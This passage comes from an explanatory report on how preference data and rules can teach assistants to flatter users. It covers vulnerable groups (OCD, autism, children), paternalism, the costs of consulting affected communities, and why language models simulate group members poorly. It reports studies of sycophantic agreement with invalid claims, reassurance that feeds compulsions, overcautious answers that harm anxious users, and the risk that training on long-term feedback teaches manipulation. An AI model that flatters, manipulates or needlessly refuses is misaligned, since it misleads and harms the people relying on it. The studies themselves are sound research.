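If raters generally prefer answers that agree with the user, ordinary preference data could also teach a model to flatter people. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in three datasets. They used a language model to score how strongly each answer agreed with the user, then counted how often the preferred answer agreed more or less than the alternative.

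| Dataset | Who judged | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Preferred answer less agreeable | Margin for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site for comparing models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Paid raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

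Community Alignment has a smaller margin partly because it has many more ties. Even with ties excluded, people preferred the more agreeable answer 52% of the time in Community Alignment, compared with about 59% in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

Agreement is often right, so the researchers also considered whether the user's claim was valid. Raters in all three datasets favored agreement with valid factual claims. Their preferences differed on invalid claims about morals or relationships, such as a man's insistence that one missed birthday proves his sister hates him. Raters favored agreement with such claims by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but favored the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's margin was also about twice as large for high-stakes claims as for low-stakes ones.

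The datasets differ in their raters, questions, instructions and answers, so it's unclear which of these matters most. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena's users may have picked whatever they personally liked, while Community Alignment's raters may have thought more about values. The researchers didn't train models on the three datasets to see whether the differences carry over to the models.

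A written rule can also encourage flattery. In a separate experiment, the researchers chose 20 values that seemed likely to make an AI judge favor agreement, including empathy and supportiveness, and had a model turn them into instructions for the judge. The instructions for "user-centricity" rewarded answers that treat the user as "the authority on their own situation". A disabled person might reasonably ask any professional to treat them this way.

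A small model trained to satisfy each value agreed inappropriately more often than one trained on its opposite. The effect was modest but consistent, with average rates of 39.9% and 36.9%. A group that writes a rule asking for support should therefore also say when the assistant should disagree.

### When a group likes what others distrust

Parents were more wary than their children of the chatbot that promised always to listen. Kim and colleagues also found that children who preferred it had weaker family relationships than those who preferred the plain chatbot, averaging 46.6 compared with 51.9 on a scale where 50 is typical and the standard deviation is 10. They were more anxious (51.3, compared with 44.9) and more stressed, but their depressive symptoms did not clearly differ.

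Children who liked the warm chatbot had close to typical anxiety, while the roughly 35 who chose the plain one were unusually calm, so these averages are less alarming than they may sound. A preference for warmth is too common to be a warning sign in itself. Rizvi notes that autistic people may not share it.

The children felt emotionally closer to the warm chatbot but did not find it clearly more helpful. They only read the conversations, so the study can't show whether months of talking to such a chatbot would harm them. A lonely child may like it because it offers something missing at home or school. Talking to it could give that child the confidence to approach classmates or make approaching them seem unnecessary.

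Autistic workers and a job coach disagreed about advice rather than warmth. In *It's the only thing I can trust*, Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024) had 11 autistic adults ask two chatbots about communication problems at work. One was GPT-4, and the other was secretly a graduate student who had consulted a specialist about supporting neurodivergent coworkers. Nine of the 11 preferred GPT-4, and on a seven-point scale they rated its helpfulness 5.75 on average, compared with 4.2 for the student.

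A counselor who coaches autistic job-seekers then reviewed the conversations. She thought some of GPT-4's advice was excellent, such as keeping written records of a conflict with a supervisor, but other advice worried her. Telling someone to "be approachable" assumes they know how to look approachable, and the advice tended to assume difficult meetings would go well. She feared that a worker who followed GPT-4's script for requesting accommodations would be stuck if the supervisor refused.

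The workers and the counselor were partly judging different things. The workers liked the clear formatting, quick replies, privacy and being able to ask without being judged, while the counselor was thinking about what would happen when they acted on the advice, which nobody checked. The workers also hadn't rejected expert help, since their alternative in the study was a student, and five of them said they had nobody to rely on for such advice.

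### The case against overruling people

Overruling people's preferences for their own good is paternalism, and members of vulnerable groups have more reason than most to resent it. Other adults drink, climb mountains and confide in unsuitable friends without having to prove that it benefits them. Disability advocates use the term "dignity of risk" for the idea that protecting a person from every bad outcome also takes away the chance to learn, form relationships and run their own life. If a company makes its assistant warm to most users but plain to a lonely autistic man because it fears he'll become attached, it denies him an option that others have.

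Professionals have also been badly wrong about disabled people's interests. In 1880 an international congress of educators in Milan endorsed teaching deaf children through speech alone, and many schools suppressed sign language for generations. In the twentieth century, doctors in several countries sterilized disabled people and claimed it was for their own good as well as society's.

Jang and colleagues describe a much milder conflict today, in which practitioners encourage autistic clients to fit in at work, sometimes against the clients' wishes. An autistic adult interviewed by Wohn and colleagues said that advice written for an autistic user read "like neurotypical advice for autistics". Experts who call a preference harmful may only be defending a norm.

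Refusing to help can do harm too. One of Barkhuff's posters hated AI but asked it for reassurance during a spiral because they feared they would otherwise harm themselves. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026) reports that autistic users rely on ChatGPT to regulate their emotions. In the numerical example, if the assistant suddenly stopped reassuring the woman, she would end the first evening 5 points above her old level instead of 1. A therapist could help her through that evening, but she may not have one.

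Cautious answers aren't necessarily safe either. In *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment*, Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), two of whom are current or former OCD patients, argue that too much caution harms anxious people. For example, telling someone to watch for symptoms of a very unlikely illness can start a new round of checking. They suspect that such advice mainly protects companies. They also oppose giving AI companies people's mental health details, and want assistants to avoid excessive caution with everyone.

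Companies can override users' choices without asking. Wu reports that in September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had selected a different one. A user in Lai's study had already compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" for removing GPT-4o. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (27.7% versus 14.9%).

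These arguments are strong against refusals, hidden substitutions and restrictions that apply only to people with a diagnosis, but much weaker against a developer's decision not to train on clicks. The woman may be entitled to ask for reassurance every night, but not to an assistant trained to exploit her anxiety. People also need accurate information to choose their own risks, and an assistant trained to please them may withhold it.

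The objection is much weaker if she has asked for help in stopping. Suppose that on a calm afternoon she tells the assistant not to answer the cyclist question again. If the assistant then declined to answer it at midnight, it would be following her own earlier decision rather than a company's view of her interests. She should be able to cancel the instruction, perhaps after a day's delay, and the assistant should still respond if she says she might hurt herself.

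### Can the conflict be narrowed?

Deliberation may help people turn immediate choices into considered ones, though the evidence is suggestive at best. Some people who seek reassurance from AI say on reflection that they want to stop, and OpenAI's testers noticed things after long use that had not shown up in quick ratings, but neither case tested deliberation itself.

Researchers could test this directly by asking people with OCD to choose between answers, discuss how reassurance affects the condition, and choose again. Clinicians leading the discussions might simply teach participants the clinical view, so people with OCD should lead some of them. Researchers would then need to find out whether the second set of choices led to better lives.

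That requires following people over time, and the result can reverse depending on when they are surveyed. If the woman in the numerical example stops asking, on the seventh evening she is still 2 points above her old level, compared with 1 point if she had continued, so a survey that week would make reassurance look better. From the tenth evening she is better off than if she had continued, but it takes about four weeks for the benefit to outweigh the difficult first days.

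To detect a fairly small effect (d = 0.2), a trial would need about 400 people in each group. It would also have to keep contacting people who stopped using the assistant. Otherwise, a version that drove away the most distressed users could appear to have improved everyone's health.

The choice of what to measure matters as much as the timing. OpenAI's promise to weigh long-term satisfaction improves on counting clicks, but a person can be satisfied for years with something that isolates her. The Los Angeles depression trial showed that researchers can follow people for three years, and that their conclusion may depend on whether they measure symptoms or wellness.

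Some researchers test the assistant's behavior instead. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) includes simulated users with OCD who keep asking for reassurance, to see whether a chatbot reinforces this pattern or gently limits it. Such tests are quick and put nobody at risk, but they assume that gentle limits help.

Follow-up results are also safer for checking a model than for training it. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as developers get better at training models on long-term feedback. Rewarding an assistant for what users say a month later could train it to influence what they say.

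People who have recovered, or who manage a condition well, can compare how an answer felt with what happened afterward. But they don't all emphasize the same danger. Barkhuff worries mainly about chatbots that reassure too readily, while Guo and colleagues worry more about excessive caution and treat direct reassurance as neutral.

Guo and colleagues' small test suggests where such judgments may be most useful. A co-author who had helped write the test's health questions labeled the chatbots' answers, and a second rater independently labeled ten of them. The two agreed on whether an answer dwelt on the worst outcome in nine of the ten cases, but on whether it was balanced in only four. Ten answers are too few to settle anything, but if the pattern held, people with experience of OCD could more easily agree on what an assistant should avoid than on what it should say.

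One approach might still be consistent with both papers. The assistant could tell the woman once that she almost certainly didn't hit anyone, without listing rare exceptions. If she asked again, it could point out that she had already asked and offer to help her tolerate the uncertainty.

She may try this for a month, learn how reassurance affects OCD, and still want the old answers. The remaining disagreement is about her right to choose. For an adult, that right is a strong reason to keep answering truthfully. It is a weaker reason for a 12-year-old, who has had less chance to learn what a month of reassurance does.

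## What does participation cost, and who pays?

Helping people with OCD think through their choices, and then following up with them for months, costs far more than counting their clicks. Health researchers have published some budgets for this kind of work, but the totals are hard to compare because each leaves out different costs.

### What health projects have spent

*A Costing Template* (Vasquez, Bailey and Prudon, 2025) calculates the cost of designing a dementia advisory board, setting it up, running it for a year and evaluating it. The total was 150,229 Australian dollars, or about €84,000. Design accounted for 43% of the total and the year of operation for 19%, so a second year might cost less than 30,000 dollars. The board's members contributed 5% of the hours. Nearly all the rest was staff time, much of it the head researcher's. Vasquez and colleagues think the board would have been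 cheaper if members and junior staff had helped design it.

*The costs of partner engagement in research* (Creel, Cronin and colleagues, 2026) tracked four health projects in Colorado over their first 18 months, which covered mainly planning. Direct costs (staff time, payments to partners and meeting expenses) ranged from $2,095 to $23,475. The projects offered partners $50 to $100 an hour. The study also valued the time partners could have spent on something else at $2,968 to $20,887, which was at least half of each project's total costs. In some projects, payments covered only part of this value. Some partners turned the money down, and others sat on hospital committees that nobody expected to pay separately.

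A third budget comes from a trial of two sedatives for emergency patients who need a breathing tube. Such patients can't consent beforehand, so US rules require researchers to consult the community first. In *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice*, Lewis, Israel and colleagues (2026) estimated that the consultation cost $83,080 across six sites. This covers only 341 hours of research staff time at $80 an hour and 310 hours of physicians' time at $180, including overhead. It leaves out the coordinating center's work and any money paid to the people consulted. Telling the wider public about the trial cost another $29,851.

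Budgets can also leave out staff time. A British patient group on brain surgery planned to spend £12,100 over three years, according to *Science for tomorrow's neurosurgery*. This included £5,400 for patients' meeting fees, £3,000 for a facilitator and £3,000 for an illustrator who drew the themes of each meeting, but nothing for the researchers' time. De Simoni, Jackson and colleagues (2023), who run an asthma patient group, recommend in *Patient and public involvement in research* that a project with more than £1 million fund a research fellow and an administrator, each for a fifth to a half of full-time hours.

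In *Patient and public involvement in health research in Norway*, Aas, Distefano and colleagues (2023) surveyed 355 researchers and 129 patients or relatives who had contributed to research. Most of the researchers had not included involvement in the study budget. About a third of the contributors received no compensation, and a similar share said the work took longer than they had expected. Aas and colleagues cite a Welsh trials unit that sets aside at least 1% of the research budget for involvement, which would be at least $100,000 for a $10 million project.

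When a consultation budget looks small, it is often because the people consulted gave some of their time unpaid. A charity that lends its staff and contacts to an AI company for free would also be subsidizing the company.

### How many people are enough?

Preference data adds a cost that an advisory board doesn't have, because it takes many people to measure what a group prefers. Suppose half of a group prefers the warmer of two answers. In a random sample of n members, the 95% margin of error on that share is

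margin = 0.98 / √n

A representative sample of 1,000 people would contain about 20 members of a group that makes up 2% of the population. If half of those 20 gave a particular answer, the margin of error would be 22 percentage points, so the true share of the group could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%.

| Members in the sample | Margin of error | General public to screen for a 2% group |
|---|---|---|
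| 20 | 22 points | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10 points | 5,000 |
| 400 | 5 points | 20,000 |
| 1,600 | 2.5 points | 80,000 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people. Recruiting through charities avoids screening 20,000 strangers, but a margin calculated for a random sample will then understate the likely error. Four hundred members of autism charities could differ as a group from autistic people who have never joined one.

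How the developer divides the work also matters. If each of 400 members compares 60 pairs of answers, the developer gets 24,000 judgments. It could show everyone the same 60 pairs and estimate the group's view of each to within 5 percentage points, which suits a test. Or it could spread the judgments over 2,400 pairs, with ten people judging each. The margin of error on any one pair would be 31 points, but a reward model would train on far more situations and could learn from the overall pattern.

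### An illustrative budget

The quantities in the next table are assumptions, chosen to show which costs matter most, but the hourly rates are real. Zhang and colleagues report that raters for the Community Alignment dataset earned $28 to $90 an hour, and the median rater made 67 comparisons. The rates for partners, staff and experts come from the Colorado projects and the sedative trial.

| Cost | Assumption for one group | One group | Ten groups |
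|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' pay | 400 members, 4 hours each with training, at $28–90 | $44,800–144,000 | $448,000–1,440,000 |
| Community partners | 10 partners, 40 hours each, at $50–100 | $20,000–40,000 | $200,000–400,000 |
| Recruitment | $50–150 per rater, paid to organizations | $20,000–60,000 | $200,000–600,000 |
| Support and access | 500–1,000 staff hours at $80 | $40,000–80,000 | $400,000–800,000 |
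| Expert review | 100–200 hours at $180 | $18,000–36,000 | $180,000–360,000 |
| Two repeats for new models | 100 members for 2 hours each time, plus 200–300 staff hours in all | $27,200–60,000 | $272,000–600,000 |
| Total | | $170,000–420,000 | $1.7–4.2 million |

Raters' pay for the first round is at most about a third of the total cost, so a developer that simply multiplied the number of raters by an hourly rate would badly underestimate the budget. The most uncertain item is support and access, estimated at between 75 minutes and two and a half hours of staff time per rater. That might cover a phone call before and after the task, but sign language interpreters or personal assistants would cost more. Hilton, Megson and colleagues warn researchers who involve people with dementia not to underestimate the time, training and support this takes, in *What really is nontokenistic fully inclusive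 patient and public involvement/engagement in research?*

Ten groups needn't cost ten times as much as one. Sharing staff and experts might halve those two costs, saving $290,000 to $580,000. But ten groups form 45 possible pairs, such as people who are both blind and autistic. Sampling 400 people from each pair would require another 18,000 people, so a developer would have to choose the combinations that matter most.

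The hourly range may also be unfair. The labeling company behind Community Alignment set pay by country and education level. Under the same rule, a man who left school early because of his psychosis would earn less than a graduate with the same illness for making the same judgment about psychosis. A single rate within each country would avoid this.

A large AI company could afford the budget for ten groups, but most disability charities could not afford the budget for one. The company also benefits most directly from the data, so it has the strongest reason to pay. But raters and partners who depend on a company's money may hesitate to criticize it. To address this, several developers could pay into a fund that an independent body manages. The asthma group is a partial precedent. Steady funding from a charity let it advise many research teams, and outside teams reimbursed it for its help.

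### Costs outside the budget

Consulting people properly takes time. The coordinating center in the sedative trial needed 12 months for its consultation and publicity, and the five other sites needed nine. Earlier trials of this kind took up to three years. Collecting ratings can be much faster. Zhang and colleagues collected their comparisons in two waves of less than four weeks each. Building relationships and agreeing on what to ask take longer. If a developer began consulting only after users reported a harmful answer, the answer might go on harming people in the meantime, and the developer might replace the model before the consultation finished. A standing panel would shorten the wait, but the developer would have to pay for it even in months when it had little to ask.

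The work can also harm raters. Judging answers about self-harm may bring back the worst period of someone's life. Community Alignment's rates are a poor guide to this harm, because the project left mental health, physical health and abuse out of the questions it prepared for raters, though raters could still raise such subjects in their own questions. De Simoni and colleagues list physical and emotional burden among the things that staff must be able to deal with, but they don't estimate how often it occurs. At a minimum, raters should be able to skip an item or stop early without losing pay, because otherwise those who most need the money will find it hardest to stop.

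Small groups can run out of willing members. Creel and colleagues warn that projects tend to keep inviting the same partners. The asthma group has just over 100 members, and in two years it helped with 27 grant applications and 18 requests from doctoral students, among other work. Its staff track who does what so that nobody takes on too much. AI developers could create much greater demand. If five companies each wanted 400 blind raters from an organization with 500 willing members, each member would receive four requests on average. If the companies shared one dataset, the average would fall below one.

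Taking part can expose a private condition. *KI-selskap samler inn arbeidernes persondata* (Nag, 2026) describes a French report from October 2026 that accuses AI companies of taking sensitive data from the European workers who train their models and sharing it with other companies. Workers said they often had to hand over biometric data. If a rater is hired because she has psychosis, even the payment record could reveal her diagnosis. A charity could recruit and pay the raters and give the developer only their judgments, but in a small group a written explanation might still identify the rater who wrote it.

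Using people's own conversations with an assistant doesn't avoid this problem. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported from leaked documents that human reviewers read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that the prompts can include sensitive personal information. If a reviewer reads a teenager's chat about self-harm, the teenager loses privacy as a rater would, but without a rater's pay or support.

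*Supporting meaningful contributions of people affected by Parkinson's throughout the research process* cautions that paying contributors may affect their welfare benefits, which is a particular barrier for groups that research already underserves. A disabled woman who earned $360 for four hours of rating could lose more than that if the payment led to a review of her benefits. Developers should offer benefits advice before anyone signs up, and let people choose a smaller payment or another form of thanks.

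All this is in addition to any loss to other users when a developer gives one group's judgments more weight.

### Can a model play a group member?

A developer could avoid most of these costs by asking a language model to answer as an autistic person would. A thousand such answers cost very little and don't expose anyone's diagnosis. *The Personality Trap* (2026) reviews earlier research on replacing human participants with models, in which some studies found that models match human patterns of response and others found systematic failures.

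In one of two 2026 studies on autism, *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues gave ten models 2,120 sentences from Reddit discussions about autism. They asked each model to rewrite every sentence twice, once as an autistic person talking to other autistic people and once as a non-autistic person talking to other non-autistic people. Mistral NeMo often wrote a coherent non-autistic version but returned only a heading for the autistic one. Dolphin Mistral made up new content based on stereotypes, and other models described the task instead of doing it.

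These failures are weaker evidence about autism than they seem. The ten models were small, and some were safety filters not designed for creative rewriting. Among the usable rewrites, the versions written in the autistic role kept only slightly fewer of the original words and preserved the meaning equally well. Rizvi and colleagues say that most models wrote nearly identical text for both roles, but the average similarity was 0.66, where 1 means identical, and blank answers raised some of the scores.

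The comparison with two autistic adults covered only 15 sentences, but it shows what a model can miss. One sentence was "Was autism speak good back in the day". The autistic readers recognized a sincere question about Autism Speaks, a well-known and controversial organization. One model misread it as a question about the way autistic people talk. The two readers also disagreed on three of the sentences, and simulating a single member would hide such disagreement.

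*Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (Park, Beltran and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o mini to simulate four students, one of them autistic, working on a group assignment. The researchers ran the simulation 120 times and interviewed the characters after each conversation. The non-autistic characters said they had treated the autistic one differently because of autism in 77% of cases. The autistic characters rated their treatment 9.2 out of 10 and reported hardly any difference. A developer that relied on the simulated autistic characters for feedback would conclude that they had been treated well and much like everyone else.

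Park and colleagues wanted to expose the model's assumptions rather than to replace autistic people, and they did not compare the characters with real students. Some of their questions mentioned autism directly, which may have led the model to emphasize it more. The model, GPT-4o mini, is also old by now.

Newer models still have trouble simulating members of a group, at least in opinion surveys. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on real surveys from the United States and 63 countries. On the American questions, no model predicted individual answers better than a simple table of the usual answers from people of the same age, education and so on. On the international ones, all four were 11 to 22 points less accurate. They also exaggerated the gaps between groups two- to fourfold, and larger models were no better. If autistic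 and other users differed by 10 points in how many wanted a plain style, such a simulation might show a gap of 20 to 40 points, and the developer might build a separate mode that few people needed.

People who belong to several groups are harder still to simulate. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, used the errors of eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to find out which identities affected their answers. A model makes different typical mistakes when it plays a Black American than when it plays a Republican. If both identities affect its answers when it plays a Black Republican, it should make both kinds of mistake. In 75 to 82% of comparisons, the mistakes looked more like those for one identity alone. For the main model tested, the figure expected by chance was about 40% if it combined the identities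 perfectly and 84% if it always used only one. The surveys did not cover disability, but a model asked to play an autistic teenager could easily answer as any teenager, or as a stereotypical autistic adult.

Running a simulation more times doesn't help because, as *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) points out, more answers from one model are repeated samples from one system rather than additional independent respondents. A thousand simulated members would produce a tiny margin of error around the model's average answer, which may be far from what the group believes.

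Simulation also faces an objection of principle. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that speaking for people through simulated characters, without giving them a voice, would be "technocratic ventriloquism". Even a perfect simulation of autistic people couldn't refuse to renew a license or hold the developer to a promise.

Simulations can still save money before real people take part. *NeuroDivSim* (2026), a tool that models how neurodivergent people might use an interface, lets designers inspect and edit its assumptions, and it is not presented as speaking for anyone. A developer could similarly use a model to find confusing questions or draft varied answers for members to judge. None of these studies tested whether a model playing a group member would choose the same assistant answers as real members. A developer with judgments from 400 members could test this at almost no extra cost.

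### What a small budget can buy

Lewis and colleagues recorded staff hours and attendance for each form of input in the sedative trial, which allows a rough estimate of what each form costs. These estimates multiply the average hours by the hourly rates and again leave out payments to participants and the coordinating center's work.

| Form of input | People who took part | Staff cost per person |
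|---|---|---|
| Survey in a hospital waiting room | 789 | $21 |
| Public meeting | 156 | $240 |
| Two-hour panel of people with relevant experience | 82 | $360 |

The survey was by far the cheapest per person, and 96% of respondents thought the trial was important. The panels cost 17 times as much per person, but members could raise subjects the survey didn't cover. The researchers used the panels' feedback to revise patient documents and change how they trained staff to approach families.

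With $20,000, a developer could run about four such panels of ten people each and pay everyone $50 to $100 an hour. Forty people are enough to discover problems. If one in ten people in a group has experienced a particular harm, a random panel of ten has a 65% chance of including at least one of them, and four panels have a 99% chance. Forty people are too few to measure what the group prefers, since the margin of error is about 15 points.

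Spending the same $20,000 on preference data would buy four hours each from 55 to 180 raters, with nothing left for recruitment or support. General raters would easily outvote them in fine-tuning, while a rule from the panels wouldn't need a majority. Paid panels that produce specific rules and tests are therefore probably the best choice for a small budget. A survey could follow if the panels disagreed about something important, and a large set of preference data would come last. The exception is a task with a checkable answer, such as reading medicine bottles, where photos taken by blind people would be more useful than a discussion.

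This ranking rests mostly on arithmetic. No study in this literature has compared the assistants that result from spending equal amounts on panels, surveys and preference data. Even the sedative trial doesn't show which form of input was worth its cost, because Lewis and colleagues did not count the changes each one led to. Creel and colleagues doubt that researchers can trace better health to engagement at all, and suggest measuring more immediate results, such as how many people a program reaches.
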